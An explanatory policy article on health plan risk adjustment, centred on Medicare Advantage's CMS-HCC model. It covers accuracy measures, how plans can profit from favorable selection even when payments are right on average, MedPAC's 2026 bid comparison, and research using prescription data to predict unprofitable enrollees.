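# How health plans can still select low-risk members when payments follow accurate cost predictions

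## How plans are paid by predicted cost

Risk adjustment is the practice of paying a health plan more or less for each member according to that member's predicted cost. Governments use it where private plans compete to provide insurance that is largely publicly funded. The United States uses it in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, and in the individual marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act created. The Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland use it in their main health insurance systems. The aim is to keep plans from profiting merely because their members are healthy. But even when a formula predicts costs correctly on average, a plan can be better off with one person than with another who has the same predicted cost, and it can act on that difference without turning anyone away.

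Medicare is the US federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities or kidney failure. Beneficiaries can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or choose a Medicare Advantage plan, which pays for their care out of a fixed sum from the government. About 34.9 million people, 55 percent of those eligible, were in Medicare Advantage plans in July 2025, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. The plans still covered more than half of beneficiaries in 2026, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* by the health policy organization KFF. MedPAC estimates that the government paid the plans $537 billion in 2025, not counting drug coverage, and projects $615 billion for 2026, or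 $16,242 per member.

### Why a flat payment rewards a plan for healthy members

A capitation payment is a fixed amount per member per month, whatever care the member uses. Because the plan bears the loss if it spends too much, it has a reason to manage its members' conditions and keep costs down, as MedPAC's *Improving the accuracy of Medicare Advantage payments* (2022) explains. Capitation also rewards a plan for having members who need little care in the first place.

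Large sums are at stake because medical spending is so uneven. *Risk Adjustment in Medicare Advantage* (2024), by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, reports that roughly 60 percent of spending goes to the most expensive tenth of beneficiaries. It also reports that among people aged 65 and over who were not on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, the least expensive tenth cost an average of $43 each in 2019 and the most expensive tenth $67,768. A plan paid a flat $10,000 per person would keep nearly all of it for the first group and lose almost $58,000 per person on the second.

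Much of that gap is unpredictable, and a plan with many members can absorb it, but some is easy to predict. Long-term residents of nursing homes and similar institutions cost $22,916 on average in 2019, against $10,718 for people living in the community. Until 2000 Medicare did adjust its payments for institutional residence, as well as for age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and county, but for almost nothing else about a person's health. A plan therefore received the same payment for a 74-year-old man with heart failure as for a healthy man of the same age in the same county.

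The law addresses part of the problem by barring plans from choosing their members. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Election process* requires a Medicare Advantage organization to "accept without restriction" eligible people who pick one of its plans during the set enrollment periods. The organization may not deny or limit coverage because of a medical condition, past claims, disability or anything else related to health. This prohibition was already in force in 2010, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Discrimination against beneficiaries prohibited*. eCFR's current *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* also requires plans to charge a uniform premium for uniform benefits throughout their service area, and forbids them to design benefits that discourage enrollment or encourage people to leave.

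These rules control how a plan handles applications much more tightly than they control who applies. People choose among plans by comparing premiums, copayments, doctors and extra benefits. CMS gives the example of a plan that sets high copayments for specialist visits, which people who need specialists might not join. The ban on discriminatory design covers this case in principle, but a copayment also discourages unnecessary visits, and a regulator who looks at the copayment alone cannot tell which purpose the plan intended. CMS also limits the charges themselves. From 2026 a plan may charge members up to 30 to 50 percent of the cost of a specialist visit, with the higher figure allowed only for plans that set a low limit on members' yearly out-of-pocket spending. Within those limits a plan can still make itself more or less attractive to people who need specialists, and if its payment doesn't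 account for that need, it has a reason to discourage them from joining.

Cherry-picking means attracting members who will cost less than the plan is paid for them. Dumping means getting people to leave or stay away because they will cost more than the payment. A plan has favorable selection when its members, for whatever reason, would cost less than predicted even if the plan did nothing to manage their care.

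A plan can benefit from favorable selection without intending to. Suppose two people have the same diagnoses. One dislikes doctors and rarely sees them, so a restricted network and a requirement to get approval for scans would hardly affect that person. The other sees four specialists and would be affected much more. If the first joins a private plan and the second stays in traditional Medicare, the plan gains without having recruited or excluded anyone. MedPAC lists several possible causes of favorable selection, including differences in people's propensity to use care, health differences that the payment formula does not capture, and benefit designs that appeal less to people whose costs the formula underpredicts. It says that in many cases the available data make it impossible to separate these causes. A finding that a plan's members cost less than predicted is therefore weak evidence,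 by itself, that the plan sought them out.

### From diagnoses to a risk score

Risk adjustment is meant to weaken the motive to select low-risk members by paying plans enough for sick members that plans have no reason to avoid them. Since 2004, Medicare has calculated the adjustment with the CMS-HCC (hierarchical condition category) model, a regression that predicts a member's cost from age, sex, Medicaid status and groups of diagnoses.

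CMS fits the model on people in traditional Medicare because it has complete records of their diagnoses and spending. For the current version, V28, the sample is 29.3 million people. CMS used the diagnoses that hospitals and clinicians recorded in 2018 to predict what Medicare spent on the same people in 2019. Because of this one-year lag, the model gives more weight to lasting illness, and less to sudden events such as accidents, than a model that used diagnoses and spending from the same year. A same-year model would also come closer to reimbursing plans for their costs after the fact.

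CMS assigns about 74,000 diagnosis codes to 266 categories of related conditions, but only 115 categories count toward payment, and about nine in ten codes add nothing. CMS leaves out vague symptoms, temporary conditions such as appendicitis, and conditions that doctors have a lot of discretion in treating or recording, such as osteoarthritis. Within a family of related conditions, only the most severe counts, so if a member has both a heart attack and unstable angina on record, the plan receives the amount for the heart attack alone. The amounts for unrelated conditions are added together.

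A linear regression then puts a price on each characteristic. It picks the set of dollar amounts that makes the squared differences between actual and predicted spending, added up over everyone in the sample, as small as possible. The prediction for any one person is a sum:

predicted spending = amount for age and sex + amount for each condition + extra amounts for certain pairs of conditions and for having many conditions

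For people living in the community, the extra payment for having many conditions starts at five conditions. CMS estimates a separate version of the model for each of six community groups, defined by Medicaid status and by whether a person is over 65 or qualifies through disability. A seventh version covers people in institutions. An eighth scores new enrollees on demographic facts such as age and sex, because they don't yet have a full year of diagnoses.

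The last step is to divide every dollar amount by average spending per person. The result is a risk score, and a score of 1.0 means that a beneficiary's expected spending equals the average in traditional Medicare (MedPAC 2025).

In September 2026, Andy Johnson presented MedPAC's commissioners with the example of a 74-year-old woman who lives in the community, has no Medicaid benefits and has two conditions that count. The divisor in the example is $10,558, which is average 2019 spending brought up to 2024 levels (Johnson 2026, *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*).

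| Component | Score | Predicted dollars per year |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 74, community, no Medicaid | 0.395 | $4,170 |
| Diabetes that has led to chronic complications | 0.166 | $1,753 |
| Complicated vascular disease | 0.455 | $4,804 |
| Total | 1.016 | $10,727 |

Her score of 1.016 means that people who share the three facts in the table, and have no other condition that counts, cost 1.6 percent more than average. The score does not include her walking speed, her income, whether her daughter lives nearby or how she feels about hospitals. Her plan receives $10,727 whether she goes on to cost $1,000 or $60,000, and the difference between what she costs and that payment is her residual.

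CMS gives a more complex example, a 74-year-old man who lives in the community and has full Medicaid benefits. He scores 0.626 for age and sex, 0.186 for diabetes with complications, 0.406 for heart failure and 0.493 for a heart attack. He scores another 0.183 because diabetes and heart failure together cost more than the sum of their separate amounts. The total is 1.894, or $19,703 at 2019 prices. His unstable angina adds nothing because the heart attack ranks above it, and his cough and sprained wrist add nothing because they aren't in categories that count toward the score.

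CMS applies these amounts to newer diagnoses, so a member's 2025 diagnoses set the plan's payment for 2026. In early 2026 the agency proposed to re-estimate the amounts from 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending (CMS 2026), but the American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that CMS will keep the 2018 and 2019 data for 2027. CMS also cuts every Medicare Advantage score by 5.9 percent to adjust for coding intensity, the recording of more diagnoses for a member than the same person would have had in traditional Medicare.

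### How a better margin brings in more members

The risk score scales a base rate, which comes from the plan's yearly bid. The bid is the plan's estimate of what it would cost to provide standard Medicare benefits to a person of average risk. CMS compares it with a benchmark, the most that Medicare will pay for those benefits in a given county. By law the benchmark is between 95 and 115 percent of the county's average traditional Medicare spending, subject to caps, with additions for plans with high quality ratings. A plan that bids above the benchmark must charge its members the difference. A plan that bids below it, as almost all did for 2026, receives its bid plus a rebate of 50 to 70 percent of the gap. Plans must use the rebate for lower premiums, lower cost sharing or benefits that Medicare lacks, such as dental care, though some of it goes to administration and profit.

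The rebate lets a plan with favorable members offer more to new applicants. Johnson compares two plans with identical members and a standard benchmark of $1,000. Plan A has an average risk score of 1.035, while Plan B has an average of 1.085 because it records more diagnoses. With the same bid, which works out to about $900, and a rebate share of 65 percent, Plan A gets a rebate of $88 per member and Plan B gets $120. Members who cost less than predicted can also raise the rebate. If Plan A's members cost $50 less than their scores predict and it lowers its bid by $50, its rebate rises to $120 too.

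Those amounts matter to people choosing a plan. Rebates average $2,660 per member in 2026, and participants in MedPAC's yearly focus groups name the extra benefits as the main reason people choose Medicare Advantage. Johnson notes that Plan A may have to charge a premium to match its rival's benefits, or risk losing members. A plan whose members cost more than their scores predict faces the same problem. Its bid rises, its benefits shrink, and some of its members leave for competitors. Competition therefore puts pressure to select even on plans that would rather not.

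### Measuring how accurate the predictions are

Any judgment about how much room for selection remains depends on how one measures accuracy, and the usual measures answer different questions. R-squared is the share of the variation in individual costs that a formula explains. In the notation of Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, with Y for a person's actual spending, Ŷ for the prediction and Ȳ for the average, it is

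R² = 1 − Σ(Y − Ŷ)² / Σ(Y − Ȳ)²

A formula that predicted the average for everyone would have an R² of 0, and a perfect one would have an R² of 1. CMS reports 0.0077 for the demographic formula used before 2000, 0.0550 for its successor, which added diagnoses from hospital stays only, and 0.0976 for the first CMS-HCC model in 2004. V28 has an R² of 0.1355 for people aged 65 and over who live in the community without Medicaid, by far the largest group, and its R² ranges from 0.1159 to 0.1889 across the six community groups. These figures are only roughly comparable because the samples changed, but they show a clear improvement.

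An R-squared of 0.1355 leaves more than 86 percent of the variation unexplained. This overstates the room for selection, because much of that variation comes from accidents and sudden illness, which a plan cannot foresee. A plan can still select on whatever portion it could foresee using information that the formula leaves out, and R-squared does not measure how big that portion is.

The predictive ratio measures accuracy for groups instead of individuals. It is a group's predicted cost divided by its actual cost, so a ratio below 1 means that plans are underpaid for the group. Zink and Rose give the example of people with mental health or substance use disorders. If this group costs $10,000 per person on average and the formula predicts $8,000, the ratio is 0.8. Net compensation, which measures the same gap in dollars, is minus $2,000 per person. That loss gives an insurer a reason to design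 its plans so that these people are less likely to enroll. CMS relies mainly on predictive ratios because it pays plans for large groups of people, and it considers ratios between 0.90 and 1.10 reasonably accurate.

A formula is well calibrated if predicted and actual costs agree on average at every level of predicted cost. (CMS also uses "calibrate" to mean estimating the model on a set of data.) To check this, CMS sorts people into ten equal groups by predicted cost and calculates the ratio of predicted to actual cost for each group. Under V28, the predictions range from 2.8 percent too low to 1.4 percent too high. People must be sorted by predicted cost because sorting by actual cost would make even a well-calibrated formula look inaccurate, as the top group would include many people whose costs were unexpectedly high that year.

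These are good results, but the method of estimation guarantees some of them. If a regression has a separate amount for a condition, the least-squares fit makes total predicted and total actual spending agree among the people in the sample who have that condition, except where CMS has forced two amounts to be equal. A ratio close to 1.0 for people with cancer is therefore not much of a test. Groups that the formula does not define provide a harder test. For people without Medicaid who have no chronic conditions, V28 predicts 60 percent more spending than they incur (a predictive ratio of 1.603). The demographic formula that Medicare dropped in 2000 could have ratios at or near 1.0 for groups defined by age and sex, yet CMS says that formula left considerable scope for risk selection.

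## Why a formula that is right on average leaves profitable and unprofitable members

Leaving aside administrative costs, a plan's profit on a member is the payment minus the cost of care, or the formula's residual with its sign reversed. These gains and losses cancel out across the people on whom CMS fits the formula. They give a plan a reason to prefer one person to another only if someone could have foreseen them.

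### The part of the residual that someone can foresee

Let P be the payment, Y the member's actual cost, and E the cost that a well-informed person would have expected before the year began. Then

profit = P − Y = (P − E) + (E − Y)

The second difference, E − Y, is luck, such as a broken hip, an undetected tumor, or an expected hospital stay that never happened. Because E already reflects everything knowable in advance, luck averages zero in any group a plan could pick out beforehand, so a plan cannot improve its luck by choosing its members. The first difference, P − E, exists on the first day of the year, and a plan that attracts people for whom it is positive can expect to make money on them.

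*A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research* (van de Ven and van Kleef, 2024) calls this first part predictable profits and losses, and counts whatever either the insurer or the consumer can predict. Insurers hold years of claims, which contain far more than a list of diagnoses, and members know about care they have been putting off, such as a knee operation. An insurer that knows some people are unprofitable, but not which ones, can offer plans with different deductibles, copayments and benefits, and people who expect to need care will choose accordingly. Selection can also be unintended. *A framework for ex-ante evaluation of the potential effects of risk equalization* (van Kleef, Reuser and colleagues, 2024) cites a health maintenance organization that became known for treating chronically ill patients well and then drew a disproportionate share of predictably unprofitable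 members.

Luck has less effect on a plan's results as the plan grows. *Uncertainty in Risk Adjustment* (Mehmud, Yi and Bergmeier, 2013) measured how far actual costs differed from the predictions of an older CMS-HCC model, using a 5 percent sample of people in traditional Medicare. For a single person, the 90 percent range ran from 1.6 below the risk score to 2.81 above it. For a group of 5,000, it ran from 0.042 below to 0.046 above. A formula that used only demographic facts explained 0.5 percent of the variation in individual costs, against 12.3 percent for the full model, yet its range for a group of 5,000 was nearly the same, from 0.047 below to 0.048 above. So a large plan would hardly need a good formula if its members were a random sample of the population.

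The recorded health of insurers' members differs by much more than chance would produce. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers with healthier members pay money to insurers in the same state with sicker ones. In *Empirical Characteristics of Affordable Care Act Risk Transfer Payments*, Guan and Braverman (2022) found that chance variation in members' health could not account for at least 60 percent of the money transferred among insurers selling to small employers from 2014 to 2017. Chance variation in an insurer's total grows only with the square root of its membership, while a systematic difference grows in proportion to membership. Insurers may have attracted different people, deliberately or not, or recorded diagnoses differently. Because risk adjustment already makes these payments, the result doesn't show how much foreseeable cost the formula missed.

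### A hundred members with the same risk score

Suppose a hundred people share a risk score, and Medicare pays a plan $12,000 for each of them. Eighty use little care and cost $6,000 each, and twenty use a lot and cost $36,000 each. Their costs total $480,000 plus $720,000, or $1.2 million, which is exactly what Medicare pays for the hundred. The formula is right on average, and a plan that enrolls all of them breaks even.

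Suppose one plan's network and benefits suit light users a little better, so that 90 of every 100 members it has with this score are light users and 10 are heavy users. Those 100 members cost the plan $900,000, but its payments are still $1.2 million, so it earns $3,000 per member. A rival with 70 light users and 30 heavy users loses $3,000 per member. Nobody has refused an application, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with the risk scores.

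Chance could produce such a split only in a small plan. If people joined at random, the standard deviation of the average cost per member would be $1,200 for 100 members with this score, but only $120 for 10,000. A plan that consistently attracts nine light users for every heavy one earns $3,000 per member, whatever its size.

Suppose CMS then adds a variable that identifies 10 of the 20 heavy users, and pays $36,000 for each of them. The other 90 people, 80 light users and 10 heavy ones, cost $840,000 in total, so the payment for each falls to $9,333.

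| Type of member | Number | Cost | Profit before the new variable | Profit after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 80 | $6,000 | +$6,000 | +$3,333 |
| Heavy user, flagged | 10 | $36,000 | −$24,000 | $0 |
| Heavy user, not flagged | 10 | $36,000 | −$24,000 | −$26,667 |

The formula now explains 44 percent of the previously unexplained variation within the group, a large improvement by the usual measure. The plan's gain on each light user falls from $6,000 to $3,333. But its loss on each heavy user whom the variable misses rises from $24,000 to $26,667, because the plan now receives less for everyone without the flag.

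How much the new variable reduces a plan's profits depends on which heavy users the plan has. A plan with 90 light users, five flagged heavy users and five unflagged ones earns $1,667 per member, a little over half of what it earned before. If all ten heavy users are flagged, the plan makes $3,333 on each light user, breaks even on the heavy users, and still earns $3,000 per member. The new variable therefore weakens the reward for avoiding heavy users in general, but a plan that can avoid the unflagged ones loses no profit.

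*Improving risk equalization with constrained regression* describes a similar problem with mental illness. Paying more for some mental health diagnoses narrows the gap between costs and payments for people with mental illness as a group. But if the formula recognizes only some of the conditions, a plan may still try to deter people with mental illness by not contracting with the best mental health providers. According to the same paper, several Dutch plans have said publicly that imperfect risk adjustment discourages them from improving care for underpaid groups. These statements are better evidence of a motive than any calculation, but they don't show how often plans act on it.

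The proportions in the example are plausible. Brown, Duggan and colleagues, in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, calculated from a national survey of Medicare beneficiaries that 77 percent of people cost less than predicted, both under the old demographic formula and under the CMS-HCC model that replaced it. A few very expensive people pull the average above what most people cost, so a better formula can change who is overpaid without reducing how many are. A plan couldn't necessarily profit by seeking out all 77 percent, since many of them cost less than predicted only by luck.

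### Sick members who are cheap for their score

When payments depend on diagnoses, some sick people become more attractive to a plan than healthy ones. Costs cannot fall below zero, so a plan that receives $3,500 for a member with a risk score of 0.5 can make at most $3,500. The plan can gain more on members with higher scores, because the payment is larger and their costs vary more widely around it.

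Costs vary more among people with higher risk scores because a diagnosis covers many degrees of illness. A condition in the CMS-HCC model counts the same whether it appears on one claim or on a hundred. One person with heart failure takes tablets and sees a cardiologist twice a year, while another goes into hospital four times. Two people with no recorded illness usually differ by much less. Brown and colleagues calculated what a plan would gain at each risk score if it could avoid the costliest tenth of people. The gain would be more than $5,000 a head at a score of 2, about $7,500 at scores between 3 and 4, and more than $9,000 at a score of 5. As a share of the payment, though, it would fall from over a third at a score of 2 to about a quarter at a score of 5. Thomas Scully, who ran CMS from 2001 to 2003, said at a conference in 2011 that "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare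 is paying you $8,000" and that insurers now wanted to find a $50,000 patient.

An example from the same paper shows how this can cost the government more than a flat payment would. One third of the population is healthy and costs 5 units each, one third has cancer in remission and costs 6, and one third is receiving chemotherapy and costs 13. Under a flat payment of 8, the average cost, plans profit most from healthy people, and the government overpays by 3 for each one they enroll. If payment follows diagnosis, plans receive 5 for each healthy person, which matches the cost, and 9.5 for anyone with cancer. Plans then profit most from people in remission, and the government overpays by 3.5 for each one they enroll.

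The result depends on how much costs vary among cancer patients. If the two kinds of patient cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the overpayment would be 2.5, and adjusting for diagnoses would have saved money. The result also depends on whether a plan can influence which cancer patients join. The example assumes that attracting the cheaper ones costs the plan 2 per member, against 1 for attracting healthy people, so the plan's profit falls from 2 to 1.5 even though the overpayment rises. If attracting them cost more than 3.5, the plan would do better to accept everyone. The example shows only that better prediction can backfire, but Brown and colleagues found that after 2004 the people joining private plans had higher scores and lower costs for their scores.

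Under the first CMS-HCC model, people in the top 1 percent of risk scores cost nearly $6,000 more on average than the payment for them, because the formula underpredicted the costs of the most severe illness. A plan looking for profitable sick members would have wanted people with scores well above average but below the top 1 percent.

### Why R-squared does not measure the incentive

Two formulas can explain the same share of the variation in costs and leave very different incentives. Suppose that ten of the heavy users among the hundred members are chronically ill, and that both they and the plan know this when the year begins. The other ten heavy users have accidents that nobody could foresee. The ninety members who are not chronically ill have an expected cost of $9,333 each. CMS could add a variable for the chronic illness, or one for the accidents after they happen, as a formula based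 on same-year diagnoses would. Either variable explains 44 percent of the variation.

| Formula | Variation explained | Expected profit on each of the 90 others | Expected profit on each chronically ill member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same payment for all | 0% | +$2,667 | −$24,000 |
| Variable for chronic illness | 44% | $0 | $0 |
| Variable for accidents | 44% | +$2,963 | −$26,667 |

The variable for chronic illness removes the incentive. The variable for accidents slightly strengthens it, because the extra money for accident victims comes out of the payment for everyone else, including the chronically ill. Van de Ven and van Kleef make the same point about real formulas. Models that use same-year diagnoses usually have a higher R-squared than models that use the previous year's, but part of the improvement comes from explaining variation that no one could have predicted.

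It is hard to tell whether a given R-squared is good because, in most settings, nobody knows the highest R-squared that any prediction made in advance could reach.

The easiest way to raise R-squared is to repay plans for part of their actual costs. If a government pays half of every member's actual cost, plus a flat sum equal to half the average cost, the gap between each member's cost and the payment is half as large as under a flat payment, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. The squared gaps are then a quarter as large, which gives an R-squared of 0.75, but foreseeable losses fall only by half. The Dutch formula of 2016 had an R-squared of only 0.298, but it removed 84 percent of the predictable profits and losses on the groups that researchers examined.

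Squaring also gives little weight to errors that are small for each person. One member who costs a million euros more than predicted adds as much to the sum of squared errors as a million members who each cost 1,000 euros more. In research that van de Ven and van Kleef cite, adding socioeconomic characteristics to a Dutch formula raised its R-squared only from 0.3438 to 0.3440, even though doing so removed the predictable profits and losses on those socioeconomic groups. Suppose that individual costs have a standard deviation of $12,000, as they do among the hundred members, and that half of a population costs $300 less than predicted and the other half $300 more. Correcting the error would raise R-squared by only about 0.0006, but without the correction, a plan with 100,000 members from the lower-cost half would gain $30 million a year.

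Van de Ven and van Kleef object to using R-squared to judge incentives. They accept fitting the formula by least squares, which maximizes R-squared, because the method gives estimates with good statistical properties. They also take seriously the argument that large errors should count for more than small ones because, as economists normally assume, the harm from a distorted incentive grows with the square of the distortion. They reply that this would justify squaring the foreseeable profits and losses, whereas R-squared uses the actual ones, which are much larger. They also suggest that the harm may level off once a plan is already doing everything it can to avoid a group.

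Layton, Ellis and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring efficiency of health plan payment systems*, develop measures based on explicit models of how insurers behave. The measures estimate the harm from premiums that lead people to choose the wrong plan and from benefits that plans distort to attract profitable members. A regulator can calculate them before a payment system takes effect, but the results depend on the assumptions about behavior.

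### Measuring overpayment and underpayment by group

Net compensation is a simpler measure that needs no model of behavior. It is the average payment for a group minus the group's average cost. In a large enough group, random differences in cost average out, so net compensation is the foreseeable profit or loss per person. The group has to be one that someone could identify in advance and that the formula does not already use. A review of 71 measures, cited by van de Ven and van Kleef, concluded that calculating net compensation for selected groups is the only adequate way to measure the financial incentive to select.

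Amounts of money show a plan's profit per member more directly than predictive ratios do. A group that costs 4,000 euros per person and has a ratio of 1.1 yields a profit of 400 euros per person, while a group that costs 1,000 euros per person and has a ratio of 1.3 yields only 300. The ratio of 1.603 for people without chronic conditions under V28 is therefore a sign of overpayment, but calculating how much a plan gains from each of them also requires knowing what they cost.

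The Dutch formula of 2016 performed well but still left some groups profitable and others unprofitable. Insurers received 187 euros a year too much for each person who had reported good or very good health the year before, and 512 euros too little for each of the others. Van Kleef and colleagues calculate that if the two groups sorted themselves perfectly into separate plans, the plans' average costs after risk adjustment would differ by 699 euros per person, about 28 percent of average spending. Real sorting would be much less complete, so this is the largest gap that this division could create.

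Someone still has to choose the groups, and a group's average can hide differences between people that a plan could detect, as the average for the hundred members does. Group figures also measure only a plan's incentive to select members, not what it does in response. Because selecting members costs money, some researchers assume that plans won't act on small payment errors and ignore them. Others give more weight to underpayment for sick people than to overpayment for healthy ones, because a plan may respond to underpayment by skimping on care.

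### Whether errors that balance within a plan matter

MedPAC's staff use a different standard. Johnson accepts that the formula will overpredict for some individuals and underpredict for others, and judges payment accuracy by whether the errors balance across each plan's members. By this standard, the hundred members pose no problem as long as every plan has four light users for each heavy one. The standard has considerable merit, because a balanced plan receives the right total, can pay for everyone's care, and competes with its rivals on equal terms even if the payments for individual members are wrong.

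But the fitting method balances the errors only for people in traditional Medicare, and people who choose private plans may differ from them. In MedPAC's *September 2026 public meeting transcript* (2026), staff estimate that Medicare pays 14 percent more for a person in Medicare Advantage than it would if that person were in traditional Medicare, or about $76 billion extra in 2026. They attribute this mainly to inaccurate risk adjustment. Some of the inaccuracy comes from coding intensity rather than from who joins, but in either case the errors do not balance across the program.

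Even if payments match costs in every plan, plans may still be trying to select members. A plan with 80 light users and 20 heavy ones breaks even, but it would gain $30,000 by replacing one heavy user with a light one. If every plan acts on this and all are equally good at it, each ends up with the same mix as before and is paid exactly the right amount. Yet heavy users now find poorer networks and slower service in every plan, and the plans have spent money without changing their mix. Van Kleef and colleagues distinguish the harms of trying to select from the harms of actual sorting. Trying to select leads to poor care for unprofitable patients and wasted marketing, whether or not it succeeds. Premiums rise in the plans that sick people prefer only when members actually sort. A test of balance across plans can detect sorting, but not attempts to select that cancel out.

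### MedPAC's comparison of plan bids

On September 4, 2026, Johnson presented a first attempt at such a test. It uses 2024 bids to measure each plan's cost of providing standard Medicare benefits. The analysis divides each plan's bid by its average risk score and adjusts for local differences in traditional Medicare spending. If risk scores fully captured differences in members' needs, a plan with sicker members would have a higher bid and a proportionately higher score, so dividing the bid by the score would remove the difference.

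Risk scores accounted for much of the variation in bids, but after both adjustments, the bid at the 90th percentile was still about 40 percent above the bid at the 10th. Special-needs plans, which enroll groups such as people with both Medicare and Medicaid, had almost the same gap as other plans.

Selection could produce a gap of that size. A plan with 90 light users per hundred members has costs of $9,000 a head, and a plan with 70 has costs of $15,000, which is 67 percent more at identical risk scores. Health plans and others have told MedPAC that plans with certain health systems in their networks may attract members whose higher costs the scores do not fully cover. Such a plan would be near the top of the range even if it were run as well as its rivals.

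Coding intensity could produce the same pattern. Plan A and Plan B in Johnson's rebate example have the same members and the same bid, and differ only in the diagnoses they record. Dividing each bid by the plan's risk score would give about $870 and $829, a difference of 5 percent. Plans also differ in how well they manage care, their administrative costs and profits, and their actuaries' assumptions about the coming year. Medical expenses make up about 86 percent of plans' costs, so administration and profit are unlikely to explain the whole gap in bids. If medical expenses were identical everywhere and the other 14 percent varied between half and one and a half times its usual level, bids would differ by only about 15 percent. Differences in how efficiently plans manage care could matter much more.

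The comparison could also miss selection. A plan with favorable members would look like any other plan if it kept the gain as profit instead of lowering its bid. Johnson treats the 40 percent as a possible sign of inaccuracy and notes that there is no ideal amount of variation to compare it with. MedPAC's staff may repeat the analysis with plans' past medical costs, which leave out administration, profit and forecasting error. That would still not distinguish efficient care from favorable selection, because both make a plan's members cost less than their scores predict. One way to separate the two is to look at what members cost before they joined, when the plan could not yet have affected their care.

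## What machine learning can reveal about members the formula misprices

A plan knows much more about its members than the facts that set their risk scores. It has their past claims and prescriptions. It also has doctors' requests for approval of scans and operations, which arrive before the care has cost anything. It could also buy consumer data from other companies.

Plans could easily manipulate much of this information if payment depended on it. A plan would gain by spending more if payment rose with past spending, and by prescribing more if it rose with prescriptions. Johnson notes that extra inputs could make the formula more accurate, but that regulators also have to limit strategic behavior and paperwork. A plan that predicts costs for its own use doesn't have these problems, because its predictions don't set payments. It can also use machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns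 in data without an analyst specifying them in advance.

### How much of next year's spending anyone can predict

The economist Joseph Newhouse divided the variation in people's annual spending into three parts. Lasting differences between people make up at most 15 to 20 percent of the variation. Differences that are predictable for the coming year but then fade add another 3 to 5 percent, and the rest is random. Van de Ven and van Kleef report that, by this estimate, past spending can explain about 20 to 25 percent of the variation. Van Vliet, who compared four models of this kind in 1992, put the limit at 20 percent.

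The formulas of the time fell well short of that. In *Adjusting capitation rates using objective health measures and prior utilization*, Newhouse, Keeler and colleagues (1989) found that, among adults below retirement age, measures of health explained 20 to 30 percent of the predictable variation in spending, past use of care explained more than 40 percent, and the two together explained about 60 percent. If the predictable part is 20 to 25 percent of all variation, health measures explain only 4 to 7.5 percent of the total, and adding past use raises this to 12 to 15 percent. An insurer that knew both could therefore predict two to three times as much of the variation as a formula that used health alone.

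Newhouse, Sloss and colleagues found in *Risk Adjustment for a Children's Capitation Rate* that the profit from selection falls less than proportionately as a formula explains more of the variation in costs, because explained variation is measured in squared dollars and profit in dollars. If a formula explains 60 percent of the predictable variation, the standard deviation of what remains is √0.4, or 63 percent, of the original. A plan's possible gain per member would therefore fall by only about 37 percent.

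Early estimates of the limit on how much of the variation in spending can be predicted are no longer reliable. They come from 1970s data, and recent formulas that use only the previous year's information have reached an R-squared of 0.30 to 0.35. Van de Ven and van Kleef suggest that better treatment may have made spending more predictable by keeping more chronically ill people alive. They also point out that limits based on past spending leave out what consumers know in advance, such as a pregnancy.

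Even so, no algorithm is likely to explain most of the variation in individual spending, because a few people account for so much of it. *Very high and low residual spenders in private health insurance markets* ranks people by how far their costs exceeded the formula's prediction. In Germany, the top 0.1 percent account for 47.5 percent of the variation that the formula fails to explain, and the top 1 percent for 72.3 percent. The Dutch and US marketplace figures are very similar. A model that perfectly predicted costs for everyone outside the top 1 percent would remove only about 28 percent of the unexplained variation in Germany, but it would give an insurer nearly everything it needed for selection.

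### Identifying unprofitable members from their prescriptions

Rose, Bergquist and Layton (2017), in *Computational health economics for identification of unprofitable health care enrollees*, took the part of a profit-maximizing insurer in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. They asked whether the drugs people take could identify those who lose money for the insurer after risk adjustment. For each person they calculated

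unprofitability = C − C̄ × (S / S̄)

where C is the person's total spending, S is the risk score under the marketplace formula, and C̄ and S̄ are the averages. The calculation assumes that every plan charges a premium equal to the average cost.

The data were claims from large employers and insurers for 2012 and 2013. About 7.1 million adults aged 21 to 64 met the entry criteria, and the researchers picked 2,006,216 of them to match marketplace customers on factors such as age, region, hospital stays and spending. The median person made the insurer a $762 profit. Unprofitability averaged zero by construction, with a standard deviation of $15,617.

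To predict it, Rose and colleagues used 239 yes-or-no variables, all about drugs, such as whether a person took a drug from a certain therapeutic class, whether it was generic, and whether it treated a lasting or a short illness. They ran each of five algorithms on three sets of variables, which made 15 candidate models. The algorithms were ordinary linear regression, lasso and ridge regression (which shrink the estimated effects to avoid fitting noise), a decision tree and a small neural network. The sets were all 239 variables, a shorter list of broad drug groups, and about ten variables that a lasso selected, with drugs for HIV and multiple sclerosis added if the lasso had left them out.

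A method called super learning then combined the 15 models into a weighted average. It fitted each model on nine tenths of the data, made predictions for the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every person had predictions from models fitted without their data. It then chose the weights that made the combined predictions most accurate. The researchers also tested the whole procedure on data held out in this way.

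The combined model explained 4.6 percent of the variation in unprofitability. When the researchers replaced unprofitability with an unrelated simulated outcome, it explained 0.0 percent. A lasso with all 239 variables performed 98.7 percent as well as the combined model, and ordinary regression did nearly as well as the lasso, so the more elaborate method added little. The ten-variable set kept about 75 percent of the combined model's performance. Those variables were markers for generic and over-the-counter drugs, three types of antibiotic, antivirals (which include HIV drugs), a class that includes multiple sclerosis drugs, anti-inflammatory drugs for the ear, eye, nose and throat, fluoride, and calcium supplements.

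With an R-squared of 4.6 percent, the model's predictions have a standard deviation of √0.046 × $15,617, or about $3,350 per person, if they are right on average. The R-squared is low partly because the formula had already accounted for diagnoses and partly because of extreme cases. Insurers lost between $2.5 million and $3.7 million on each of three people, for whom the model had predicted losses of $10,000 to $35,000. Those three, out of two million, account for between 5 and 7 percent of all the variation in unprofitability, which is more than all the drug variables explained.

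An insurer could act on only some of these signals. Few people choose a plan by how it covers an antibiotic they might need for a week, but someone who takes a multiple sclerosis drug every month has good reason to check its coverage. A regulator would also struggle to respond by protecting a short list of drugs, because many classes outside the ten predicted losses about as well.

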